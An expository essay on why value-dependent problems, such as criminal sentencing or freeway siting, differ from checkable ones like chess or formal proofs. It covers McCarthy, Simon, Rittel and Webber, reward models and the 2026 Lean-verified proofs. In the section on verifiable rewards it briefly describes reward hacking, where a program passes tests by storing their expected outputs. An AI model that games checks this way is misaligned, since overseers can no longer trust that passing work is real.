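# Problems whose solutions depend on human values, and why solving ability is not enough for them

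## Solving a problem and deciding what counts as a solution

Solving a problem means getting from a description of what someone wants to an answer that provides it. Some problems come with a procedure for checking a proposed answer, such as trying a key in a lock. Many others, including a large share of the questions that courts, governments and families face, have no such procedure until somebody decides what matters and how much. These problems are value-dependent, meaning that facts and computation alone cannot determine what counts as solving them. People now bring both kinds to artificial intelligence (AI), often in the same words and to the same system, which makes it easy to miss how much they differ.

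A machine could be asked to find a forced checkmate in three moves from a given chess position, or to decide the sentence for a man with no previous convictions who broke into a house and stole a laptop and some jewellery.

The chess request brings its own test. A proposed answer consists of White's first move and a response to everything Black might then do. To check it, one plays out every line to White's third move and looks at whether Black's king is in check with no legal escape. If Black had thirty legal moves each time, that would make 30 × 30 = 900 lines. Finding the answer takes more work than checking it, since a plain search with thirty moves to choose from at each of five turns runs through 30⁵ sequences, or about 24 million. But the search and the check have the same target, and two people who want quite different things from the game will agree on whether a line ends in mate.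 (The rules of chess are a human choice too. Players settled them before anyone set up the position.)

For the burglary, the law of England and Wales gives the machine a lot of guidance. The Sentencing Act 2020 requires a court sentencing an adult to consider five purposes: punishment, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the offence. The court must also follow the official guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The guideline for domestic burglary ranges from a community order, which an offender serves outside prison through unpaid work or a curfew, for example, to six years in custody, as the New Law Journal reported before the guideline took effect in July 2022. Categories of harm and culpability determine a starting point within that range, though the Act does not separately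 require the court to stay within the range for the category.

However, the Act does not rank the five purposes. Even if the machine could forecast perfectly how each possible sentence would affect the burglar's chance of reoffending, his prospects of work and the householder's peace of mind, choosing a sentence would still require deciding how many months of his liberty a given fall in risk is worth, and whether he deserves some punishment even if it prevents nothing. Two judges with the same forecast could choose different sentences without either making a mistake of fact.

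The expected answer can also change because lawmakers change their minds, even if nobody has found an error in the old one. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, courts must start from a presumption that a custodial sentence of twelve months or less will be suspended, so that the offender does not go straight to prison. The presumption covers offenders convicted on or after 22 March 2026, according to a notice from the Sentencing Council, which writes the sentencing guidelines. An offender given ten months might have gone to prison if convicted in February, but normally would not if convicted in April.

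### The terms, with a search for a flat

The chess request has a *solution test*, which the burglary lacks. A solution test is a procedure for checking whether a proposed answer solves the problem, such as trying a key in a lock. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem "well-defined" if it has such a test.

Often people want the best answer available and would not be content with any that passes. A machine can then work with an *objective function*, a rule that gives each possible answer a score so that the machine can look for the highest. Imagine a tenant choosing between a cheap flat at £1,000 a month, fifty minutes from work, and a near flat at £1,200, twenty minutes from work. She might score each flat by starting from £2,000, subtracting the rent, and then subtracting £5 for every minute of the journey:

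score = 2,000 − rent − 5 × minutes

The cheap flat scores 750 and the near flat 700, so the cheap flat is the *optimum*, the answer with the highest score under a given objective function. A different objective function can give the same two flats a different optimum. If the tenant subtracts £10 a minute instead, the cheap flat scores 500 and the near flat 600, so the near flat is the optimum.

The £5 or £10 is a *trade-off weight*, the amount of one good worth giving up for another. The answer changes at about £6.67 a minute, where the thirty minutes saved are worth the extra £200 in rent. Inspecting the flats won't show whether the right figure is above or below that, because it depends on the tenant, who may never have settled on one.

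The burglary case also lacks weights, here for the five purposes of sentencing. When the Sentencing Council consulted on the general guideline for community and custodial sentences, some respondents wanted rehabilitation to come first among the purposes or to "have more weight". The Council kept the statutory order and added no weights because, according to its published response on the *Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline*, the weighting of each purpose "will vary from case to case". That is a defensible way to run a court, but it gives a machine no weights comparable to the tenant's £5.

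A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what is wanted. Our tenant wants a quiet home, but the listings site has no figure for quiet, so she sorts the flats by distance from a main road. This works well enough until the top result is a flat above a bar. Proxies are common in computing because a machine can only score what someone has found a way to measure. They also tend to get worse with use, because a strong search for high scores can break the link between the proxy and the goal. This is known as Goodhart's law.

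A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in words or in choices. The tenant who signs for the near flat has shown a preference for it. A *value* is something a person or group considers worth having or doing, and would give as a reason for a preference. If asked why she chose the near flat, the tenant might say she wants to be home in time to eat with her children.

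If a new railway line cuts the longer journey to fifteen minutes, her preference will probably switch to the cheap flat while her value stays the same. Someone who had recorded only her original choice would then predict the wrong flat. That choice also doesn't show which value was behind it, if any. She may dislike trains, or the letting agent may have hurried her.

Much of the research on giving AI systems human values has overlooked this difference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 well-cited papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences in their place. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the sample grew out of four papers that are largely about training systems on human preferences, and the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper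 defined value. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, substituting preferences for values looks like the normal practice in this literature, and few papers include an argument for it.

### Language models, reward and alignment

Today the machine is usually a language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its basic training consists of predicting how a piece of text continues. When a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Smart and colleagues point out that success at this does not mean the model will do well at any particular task or be safe to use.

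Developers therefore add training, much of it by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward serves the same purpose for answers as the tenant's formula did for flats.

Somebody has to supply the score, and the chess request and the burglary differ again in how that can be done. An automatic check can score a mathematical proof or a piece of software, using a proof checker or the program's tests. No such check exists for a letter of condolence. The usual method is to show people pairs of answers, record which of each pair they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The prediction then serves as the reward. It is an estimate of the raters' preferences, which are themselves a proxy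 for whatever the raters value. Those preferences also come from particular people. An influential early paper from OpenAI, quoted by Smart and colleagues, acknowledged that its method aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers.

That admission includes the word "aligned", which researchers have not used consistently. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises the usual meaning of alignment as ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", where the papers gave any.

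Alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is to be aligned and with what. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) looked for answers to those two questions in the literature and found three different ideals called alignment. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the task that its developers or users intend. Others ask whether the system makes some undesirable social trend worse in the setting where people use it. A third group wants to be sure that highly capable future systems do not pursue ends of their own and take control from people.

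A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Jha and colleagues give the example of software that recommends posts or videos and maximises the share of its recommendations that people click on. It may do exactly what its designers wanted, and critics may still call it misaligned with wider values such as truthfulness or social cohesion. Increasing that share further would not settle the dispute, which is about what the software should maximise.

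### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether AI could "solve" sentencing, city planning, or the choice of a medical treatment usually contains three other questions.

Finding the best answer under a given criterion is a matter of search and prediction. Once the tenant has written down her formula, a machine can rank ten thousand flats by it more accurately than she can, and test results are good evidence of how well it does this.

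To find out which criterion people hold, a machine has to rely on what they say, what they choose and what they later regret. Großmann calls finding the criterion an epistemic problem, a problem of knowledge, and includes in it the difficulty of predicting an action's consequences. Behaviour is only incomplete evidence of people's values, as the tenant's choice of flat showed. There may also be no fixed criterion to find, because views change over time and the use of AI may itself help to change them.

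Whether a machine may decide which criterion to use is a question about authority. A letting agent who has known a tenant for years might predict her choice perfectly and still have no right to sign the lease for her.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is yes. Suppose a machine established beyond doubt that 70% of the public wanted our burglar in prison. The judge would not be bound by that finding, because the wishes of the majority are not among the five purposes in the Act. Someone can also have the authority to decide without the relevant knowledge. A diner who tells the waiter to bring anything has handed the decision to someone who knows nothing of her tastes.

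*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns against a common confusion in AI research between finding a criterion and having the right to set it. The paper divides alignment into a technical problem, how to build constraints into a system so that they govern its behaviour, and a normative problem, what the constraints should be. Training on human feedback and training on a written list of principles both belong to the technical side. They are ways of building in constraints, and would work equally well whether the constraints were chosen by a panel of experts or by a popular vote. Collecting a million human ratings does not show that a company consulted the right people or asked them the right questions.

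*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a division into two parts is not enough, because both parts concern only the system's objectives and the split hides the institutions on which success depends. It lists what needs to be settled instead: which humans, which values, and through what processes people continue to negotiate those values. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it gives us a reason to ask separately who may decide. Someone could believe that there is a correct sentence for the burglar, and even that a machine can identify it, but still hold that only a court may impose it, while someone who finds several sentences acceptable could be content to let a machine choose among them.

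The thesis connecting these questions is that being able to solve any stated problem does not ensure stating the right one. The most direct challenge to it is the view that choosing the right problem is part of intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would do that too. The sections below take up the three questions in turn, beginning with problems whose answers a machine can check, and then test the thesis against that view.

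## Problems whose answers a machine can check

Machines do best on problems that come with a test for correct answers. The idea of defining a problem by its test comes from John McCarthy, an American computer scientist who helped found AI research. He wrote his paper on it in the summer of 1952 and published it in 1956. In his definition, the test must confirm a correct answer in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong answer or run for ever.

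With that allowance, the definition covers problems that a stricter one would exclude. One example is finding an input that makes a certain program stop. If an input is correct, running the program on it confirms the answer as soon as the program stops. If the input is wrong, the program keeps running, and an observer may never be sure that it won't stop later.

### Running a test backwards

To make the definition exact, McCarthy used the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. One can number all the Turing machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write fₘ(n) for the result when machine number m starts with the number n. If the calculation never ends, fₘ(n) has no value. A Turing machine can run any test, and a number can encode any proposed answer, so every well-defined problem takes the same form. Given m and a wanted result r, find a number g(m,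 r) such that

fₘ(g(m, r)) = r

Here the machine m is the test, r is the verdict "correct", and g(m, r) is an answer that gets that verdict. Suppose the problem is to find a number other than 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly. The machine divides 8,051 by the number n it receives and prints 1 if n is such a number. Then r is 1, and g(m, r) can be 83 or 97, because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

McCarthy pointed out that a single machine could solve every problem of this kind that has a solution, by trying each number in turn until one gives r. For 8,051 it would stop at 83.

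However, some of the calculations may never end. For example, a test might start at n, keep adding 3, and give the verdict "correct" if it lands exactly on 100. Starting from 0, it goes from 99 to 102 and never stops. A search that waited for the verdict on 0 before trying 1 would never reach 1, which is a correct answer. McCarthy's machine therefore has to interleave the calculations. It can run 0 for one step, then 0 and 1 for two steps each, then 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on, so that every number eventually gets as many steps as it needs. In this example the search finds its first answer in the twenty-sixth round, when 22 reaches 100 after 26 additions.

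If no answer exists, the search never ends, and McCarthy cited a proof that no machine can reliably give warning of this.

The search is also too slow to be practical. By the twenty-sixth round, the machine has done about 6,000 additions, while a person who reads the rule can answer "100" without doing any. McCarthy compared the method to looking for a proof by "checking in some order all possible English essays". With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

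McCarthy spends much of the paper looking for a better method but doesn't quite find one. No machine can be the fastest on every problem, because a machine that only guesses 83 will be fastest whenever the answer is 83. His main complaint about searches of this type was that they had no measure of partial success, so a near miss gave no more guidance than a wild guess. He suggested trying a method on simpler problems with known answers before spending long on the hard one.

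His definition has lasted better than his method, which he was never very attached to. In a 1982 commentary he wrote that even at the time it "didn't seem promising", and that he had spent most of that period thinking about methods that use knowledge of facts. That thinking became his 1958 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. A search that works backwards from the test uses no common sense or knowledge of the subject. He had turned to it because he could not make his other ideas definite enough that summer.

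McCarthy also put a limit on the definition, in the last of the paper's six numbered remarks. "Not every worthwhile problem is well-defined", he wrote, and he gave the case where some answers are more satisfactory than others but nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether the one in hand could be improved. Planning a delivery round is a good example. Anyone can add up the length of a route through 20 towns. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and comparing them all at a billion a second would take nearly two years. (Cleverer methods can handle 20 towns quickly, though the difficulty comes back with enough towns.)

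A faster computer would reduce that difficulty, but it would not help the court choose the burglar's sentence, because the court has no agreed way to rank the possible sentences. McCarthy was giving one example of a problem outside his definition, and he did not discuss cases where people disagree about what makes an answer better.

### Chess at four levels

Chess has an exact test at every level, but at the highest level nobody can run it.

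A program needs almost no computation to check whether a chess move is legal, because the rules define how each piece moves and forbid players from leaving their own king in check.

Checking a forced mate takes more work. The mate in three took 900 lines to check. By the same arithmetic, a mate in ten takes about 20 trillion, and a plain search for it runs through 10²⁸ sequences. Programs greatly reduce both numbers by skipping lines that cannot affect the result, but the numbers still grow quickly with the length of the mate.

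In a chess endgame, when few pieces are left, a program can often look up whether a position is won, lost or drawn. Programmers build the tables for this by first listing every possible position with a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, and marking those that are checkmate. Then they work backwards, marking a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this until they can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Such tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces, including kings, except for positions where castling is still possible.

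Even an exhaustive table may leave something for people to decide, because the rules of chess do not rank winning moves. Some tables give the move that mates soonest. Others give the move that leads soonest to a capture or a pawn move, because a game can end in a draw if each side makes fifty moves without one. Two tables can therefore give different moves for the same position and both be correct.

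Finding the best move in mid-game is the same kind of problem as the endgame. With perfect play, every position is won, lost or drawn, and one could in principle work out which. But with thirty legal moves at each of eighty turns, there would be about 10¹¹⁸ sequences to check, so chess programs use an estimate instead of the exact test. A program looks some moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Older programs mostly counted pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Most of the strongest programs now get the score from a neural network trained on a very large number of positions.

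The score is a proxy for winning, and it can mislead. Suppose a program searches eight moves ahead and is going to lose a bishop whatever it does. It may give up a pawn to delay the loss until the ninth move, which lies outside the search. It then loses both the pawn and the bishop. Herbert Simon, another of the first researchers in AI, later called chess partly ill structured for reasons like this.

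Still, these estimates are good enough to beat every human player. Because each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, developers can test a new way of scoring positions by playing thousands of games with it. The proxy may be poor in a given position, but developers can correct it using the exact results of games.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an answer involves one candidate rather than all the candidates in a search. The difference is greatest with formal proofs. Each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking a fifty-line proof takes about fifty small steps. If each line could be continued in ten ways, a blind search for the same proof would face 10⁵⁰ candidates.

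Some claims are harder to check. A chess player who announces a mate in three can show the moves, but one who says there is no mate in three has no such moves to show, and a doubter may have to repeat the whole search. Similarly, it's easy to confirm that a delivery route is 400 miles long, but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists. A related question in computer science, the P versus NP problem, asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

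A fast check makes guessing worthwhile even for someone with no good method of search. If one guess in a thousand is right and each check takes almost no time, a thousand guesses will probably include a solution, and the check will identify it. Without the check, the guesser would have a thousand conflicting answers and no quick way to tell which is right.

### How automatic checks train language models

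Language models guess much better than McCarthy's method of trying each number in turn, and training can improve their guesses further. When the reward used in training comes from an automatic check, developers call it a *verifiable reward*.

Training starts with a large set of problems that have such a check, such as programming exercises. The model writes several attempts at one problem, say eight, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. The check gives 1 to every attempt that passes and 0 to every attempt that fails. Suppose two of the eight pass, for an average of 0.25. In one common scheme, each passing attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each failing attempt as 0.25 worse. The training procedure then makes the words of the passing attempts slightly more probable and those of the failing attempts slightly less probable, and moves on to the next problem.

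Over many thousands of problems, methods that tend to produce passing answers become more common. The model may start to try small cases first or recheck a calculation, even though no one has written an example showing how.

McCarthy's complaint about partial success applies here too. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and can move to harder ones as it improves. This is close to McCarthy's advice to begin with simpler problems.

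This training has advantages over training on human judgements. A program can mark millions of attempts, and a proof checker rejects a wrong proof that a human rater might accept because it is fluent. The check is also useful after training, because a model can make many attempts at a new problem and discard the ones that fail. These advantages probably explain much of why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming.

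Automatic checks are unlikely to be the whole explanation for models' progress in software. Companies have also put a great deal of effort into software because it is commercially valuable. Progress is also easier to see where a check exists. If a model became much better at writing letters of condolence, the improvement would be hard to measure.

Some checks are more thorough than others. A proof checker examines every step of a proof, but a program's tests try only some of the inputs it might receive. If the tests use twenty inputs, a program can pass them all by storing the right outputs for those twenty, even if it fails on every other input. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is a case of Goodhart's law.

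### The mathematical results of 2026

The most striking results came in the autumn of 2026, and several used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean tests whether each step of a proof follows from the given definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026).

In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians had resolved a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the equations can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The problem was one of six then unsolved out of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

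In October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954, and such theories came to describe every fundamental force except gravity, according to *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), on the physics blog 4 gravitons. Physicists were content with Yang and Mills's work, but mathematicians wanted proof that the quantum version makes exact mathematical sense. The new proof establishes this in four dimensions for the "pure" theory, which contains the carriers of the force and no matter. It does not prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), which the prize problem also requires.

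Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's language model. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), this puts the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number.

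Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He had also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

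People who could not read the proof certified it within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, expressed full confidence in the proof. They worked through four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

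When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory compiling them, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file. The Lean and Mathlib communities then reported that several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. Using several checkers helps guard against faults in any one of them, and Lean has had at least one fault that could affect the validity of proofs. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

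All this makes the Riemann hypothesis about as certain as a mathematical result can be. But nobody yet understands why it is true, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out two days after the announcement.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. People still need to check that it is the statement they meant. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the usual symbol for the natural numbers includes zero. Someone who forgets this and writes the theorem for all natural numbers has written something false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly formed statement.

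People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse. If a careless repair added the condition that a is larger than c, the equation could never hold, because aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. A valid proof of this would take only a few lines, and Lean would accept it.

Something similar but much milder happened with the Yang-Mills proof. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's material. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. For them the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was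 Yang-Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

So the result stood despite the weakness in the formal theorem. But Lean could not have revealed that weakness, because the proof was correct. Finding it took people who knew what physicists and mathematicians mean by Yang-Mills theory and could see that the formal theorem required less. In an earlier statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues had described their work as checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones.

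The Riemann proof was much less exposed to this danger. KIberblick observed that Alpöge could not have worded the theorem's statement to suit his proof, because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The communities also used two independent tools to confirm that he had proved exactly the theorem stated there.

Other statements are far harder to vet. A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes. If the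 definitions had left a group off the list, for example, the theorem would be false and should have no proof. The proof is weaker evidence against a list that is too long, because it is easier to prove that every finite simple group is on a longer list.

Sometimes the formal statement is plainly different from the informal one. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

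Even for a well-defined problem, someone often has to first write down what people are asking, and no mechanical test can show whether they got it right. In mathematics this is usually manageable. Specialists largely agree on what Yang-Mills theory is, and when they found the formal theorem too weak, they could say what was missing. Two judges who disagree about a criminal sentence may have no shared standard for settling the disagreement.

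The Yang-Mills committee also faced questions that a better formal statement would not have answered. It found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. It also had to decide whether to withhold the proof during its review, and withholding it annoyed many mathematicians. The committee released the first Lean proof on 10 November, as Lausson reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it released everything else it held, including material it had not yet assessed. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short delay for checking was valuable. They gave up the delay because they believed the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and because physicists had not yet discussed what the policy should be.

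## Problems with no agreed test for the answer

When people write music, plan a house or choose the route of a road, they usually start without a test that the answer must pass. The American psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of such problems in the 1960s and called them "ill defined". In his 1965 book *Cognition and Thought*, he analysed the thoughts a composer spoke aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. The book made a case for using computer programs to study how people plan and solve problems, according to *On fugues and functionalism* (2020).

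Reitman noticed that the composer started with few requirements. The main one was that the result should be a fugue, which he called an "open constraint" because it left so much unspecified. The other requirements arose along the way. For instance, once a composer has chosen a theme, the second voice has to fit against it.

Two papers from 1973 reached nearly opposite conclusions about problems of this kind, and neither cites the other. Herbert Simon argued that machines could solve them with methods they already had. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail.

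### Simon's six marks of a well structured problem

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, complained that people defined an ill structured problem only by what it lacked, much as they define a UFO. He wanted to say what such problems do have, and began with the well structured ones for comparison. He thought a formal definition was impossible, so he listed six marks and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has them:

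1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between as states in a "problem space".
3. The solver can represent the moves from one state to another, including moves that it might consider but that turn out to be illegal.
4. Any knowledge that the solver can gain about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
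5. If solving the problem means acting in the outside world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and of searching for information.

The first mark is close to McCarthy's solution test. The others are easiest to see in an old puzzle that Simon mentions. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A state consists of the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there, and the side the boat is on. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, so a program can search them all in an instant.

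Few problems do as well. Simon argued that even proving a theorem in formal logic can fail the fourth mark, because the solver may bring in knowledge that nobody included when setting up the problem. Such knowledge can make a large difference. In one puzzle, a chessboard is missing two opposite corners, and the solver tries to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces an enormous search. Someone who thinks of the colours can tell without searching that the task is impossible, because every domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The puzzle would be the same on a board with no colours, but the solver would then have to think of colouring it.

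Chess fails more of the criteria for a well structured problem. No program can run the exact test for the best move in mid-game, so programs maximise an approximate score instead. Simon accepted that choosing a single move this way is a well structured problem. But a move in a real game can't be undone, and the opponent may reply in a way the program did not foresee. Simon therefore concluded that playing a whole game, which involves "continually redefining what the problem is", is an ill structured problem.

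### How an architect gives a house its structure

Simon's main example is the design of a house. Unless the architect uses a standard plan, he or she starts with no definite criterion for a good house and no list of possible houses. The structure could be a geodesic dome or an A-frame, and the material could be wood, camel hide or ice, which Simon says has been used. The architect also can't predict exactly how the finished building will behave. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

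The architect makes progress by dividing the house into parts and the parts into smaller parts. The structure includes utilities, which include plumbing, heating and electricity. The architect recalls the requirements for each part or finds them in a handbook. For the heating, Simon supposes that the house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, a difference of 75 degrees. If each square foot of the outer surface loses 0.1 units of heat an hour for each degree of difference, a house with 4,000 square feet of surface loses 75 × 0.1 × 4,000 = 30,000 units an hour. The architect's open constraint has become a problem with a test, which any heating system that can supply this much heat passes.

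Simon sketched a machine that would work the same way. One component solves whatever well structured problem it currently has. Another searches a very large memory for anything relevant to that problem's features and, when it finds something, adds a new requirement or option. Simon saw parts of this design in programs that were already fifteen years old. He concluded that there is no real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems, and that machines would need no new kind of process to deal with ill structured ones.

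Simon was right to expect that machines would manage such work. A language model can now draft a house plan from a one-paragraph description and point out a requirement the client forgot. But he was probably wrong that the methods of 1973 would be enough, because the model is a trained neural network, which has little in common with the rule-based programs he had in mind.

Simon's account also doesn't explain where the requirements come from. The handbook may recommend 70°F, but the client might prefer 62°F and lower bills. His other long example, the design of a battleship, has the same gap. He quotes a British naval administrator, Sir Oswyn Murray, who described in 1923 how some fourteen departments contributed to a new ship. Late in the process, the departments would discover that their requirements overlapped and that they could not all have the best of everything. They then met to agree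 on the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship", and the Board approved the result. Simon compares the departments to a memory divided among experts. The comparison fits what they knew about guns and engines, but it describes the meetings poorly, because people there had to decide how much of one good to give up for another.

### Tame and wicked problems

Rittel and Webber focus on decisions of that kind in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called a problem "tame" if the task is clear and everyone can tell when someone has completed it, as with forcing checkmate in five moves. They called problems without these features "wicked", in the sense of tricky or vicious, not evil. They counted nearly all questions of public policy as wicked, such as where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate and what to do about crime. The freeway example was topical,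 because San Francisco's supervisors had dropped most of the city's planned freeways in 1959 after residents protested.

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, and four of them bear on the lack of a test. The first is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Their example is poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may be a weak economy or workers' lack of skills. If workers lack skills, the problem lies partly in the schools, and someone has to say where. Poor health or living too far from work may also be causes. Each diagnosis suggests its own remedy, and Rittel and Webber claimed that finding the problem is the same as finding the solution. That seems too strong, since two officials could agree that illness keeps people poor and still disagree about whether to build clinics or raise sickness benefits. But choosing a diagnosis does rule out most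 remedies before anyone has compared them.

A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. A chess player can stop looking after finding a checkmate, but a planner working on poverty can always trace another cause, and stops when they run out of time, money or patience.

The answers to a wicked problem are good or bad, not true or false. Chemists can check each other's formula for a compound by shared standards. But many people are entitled to judge a freeway, and they judge it by different interests and values, so nobody can set the standard for all of them.

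There is also no immediate or final test of an answer. A freeway affects where people live and work for decades, and a harm that appears in its thirtieth year may outweigh all the earlier benefits. The city can't build the freeway as a trial, because its effects would be hard to undo.

Rittel and Webber also thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as if it were tame, or to tame it too early. Suppose a highway department asks its engineers for the route that costs least to build. That is a tame problem, and the route will probably run through the district with the cheapest land, where many of the poorest families live. The department has then decided to count those families' homes only at their market price, perhaps without noticing. The families can't undo the result, and they may never learn that the department had a choice.

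The charge depends on the words "too early," because the city has to settle on a route eventually and an engineer can't design a bridge without a definite brief. It is convincing against a department that fixes the brief before the people affected have had a say, or that presents the route as an engineering requirement. It would be unreasonable to make it against someone merely for simplifying a problem in order to act.

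### Three reasons for a missing test

Simon's paper contains the materials for a reply to much of this. A planner siting a freeway can work as the architect does, dividing the task and adding requirements along the way. Some properties of wicked problems also turn up in an ordinary game of chess, where players can't take moves back and stop thinking because the clock is running. If familiar methods can cope with those features in chess, they may cope with them in planning too. (The two papers don't actually disagree about chess. Rittel and Webber were writing about a forced mate, and Simon about a whole game.)

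However, unlimited computing power would remove the chess player's difficulty but not the city's. Residents could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether saving commuters four minutes a day is worth demolishing twenty homes. The tenant choosing a flat pays the rent and makes the journey herself, so she can decide for herself how to weigh them, but the freeway would mostly save time for people who would not lose their homes.

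Both papers contain a good deal of truth, because a problem can lack a usable test for quite different reasons:

- **The facts are unknown.** A buyer wants a roof that will last fifty years and has to choose one today.
- **The computation is too costly.** The rules of chess determine the best move, but no computer can work through all the continuations.
- **People have not settled what they want.** The city has no agreed view of how much a home counts against a shorter drive.

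A problem can have more than one of these difficulties. *Concepts, structures, and goals*, a paper on AI in education, divides up the subject in a similar way. It calls a problem ill-defined when the problem's essential concepts or criteria are underspecified, intractable or "open-textured", meaning that they have no sharp boundaries.

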